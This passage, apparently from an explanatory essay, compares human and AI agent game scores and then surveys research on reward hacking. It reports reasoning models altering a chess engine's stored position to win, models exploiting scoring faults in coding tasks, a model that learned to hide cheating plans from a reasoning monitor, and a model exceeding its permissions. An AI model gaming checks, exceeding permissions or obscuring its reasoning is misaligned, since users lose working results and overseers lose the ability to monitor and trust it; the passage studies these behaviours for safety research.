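Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people reached higher peaks than any agent. But the 84.3 is the average of the highest human score in each of the 20 games, so it isn't any one person's result. Between 21 and 30 students played each game, and the researchers counted only the best of them, whereas they ran an agent three times on each game and averaged its three peaks.

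Choosing the winner afterwards raises the human figure even if all the players are equally skilled. Suppose each player's peak is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 80. The average peak is 50, but the best of 25 players will reach about 78 on average. An agent with the same spread of results would get about 50, because its three runs are averaged.

The comparison with all participants avoids this problem, and Opus 5.5 is far ahead in it, 80.1 to 43.6. Even the winners averaged less than Opus, but the researchers picked them for their peak scores, so other students may have had better averages. The agents could also run programs, while the students had no code or AI tools.

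The recordings suggest that people and agents use a score differently. Li and colleagues compared the three best people in each of the games that stay the same between attempts with agents based on an older model, Opus 5. The agents repeated more of their previous actions. After a worse attempt, people set a new personal best on the next one in 13 of 39 cases (33%), compared with 52 of 238 (22%) for the agents. A player can learn from a score that a method works, but not that a better one exists. In a game about combining gems, one Opus 5 agent decided after a few failures that more valuable gems were impossible and went on making the ones it knew.

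The researchers think people explore more. That may be true of the best players, but the researchers selected them for their high scores, which people who try varied strategies are more likely to reach. In another game, in which players predict a machine's behaviour, the two best people ran 40 and 17 tests on their first attempts and none on their last.

### Knowing the goal and doing something else

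Language models learn a great deal about what people usually want. The CoastRunners agent's only information about the goal was its reward, whereas a language model trained on text about racing can explain that the aim is to finish. If misunderstanding the goal were the only cause of reward hacking, such models should have largely stopped doing it.

Chess is a useful test because the models can already state its goal and rules. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues told language models to win against a strong chess program and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game. Some reasoning models tampered with the game, for example by changing the stored position, instead of trying to win by playing. This behaviour fits Suits's definition of a cheat, someone who accepts the goal of a game but not its rules.

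The models arguably did as they were told, because the instruction was to win and didn't mention fair play. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes behaviour that is harder to defend in this way. Models given programming and research tasks exploited faults in how the tasks were scored, though they could recognise, when asked, that the user didn't intend these shortcuts. These answers don't prove that the models considered the user's wishes while working, but they do show that the models knew enough to do so.

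Turner's account of training offers one explanation. If a model gets reward whenever its code passes a check, training strengthens whatever led to passing. If a trick also passes the check, it earns the same reward as working code, even when the model knows the user wanted working code. The model can therefore get better at both describing the intended goal and exploiting the check.

Developers might hope to catch this by reading a model's reasoning, but training can make that reasoning less revealing. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating. The researchers advised developers against putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

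Newer models may disregard people's intentions less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for the public, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Astra apparently cheated in a StarCraft tournament later the same year.
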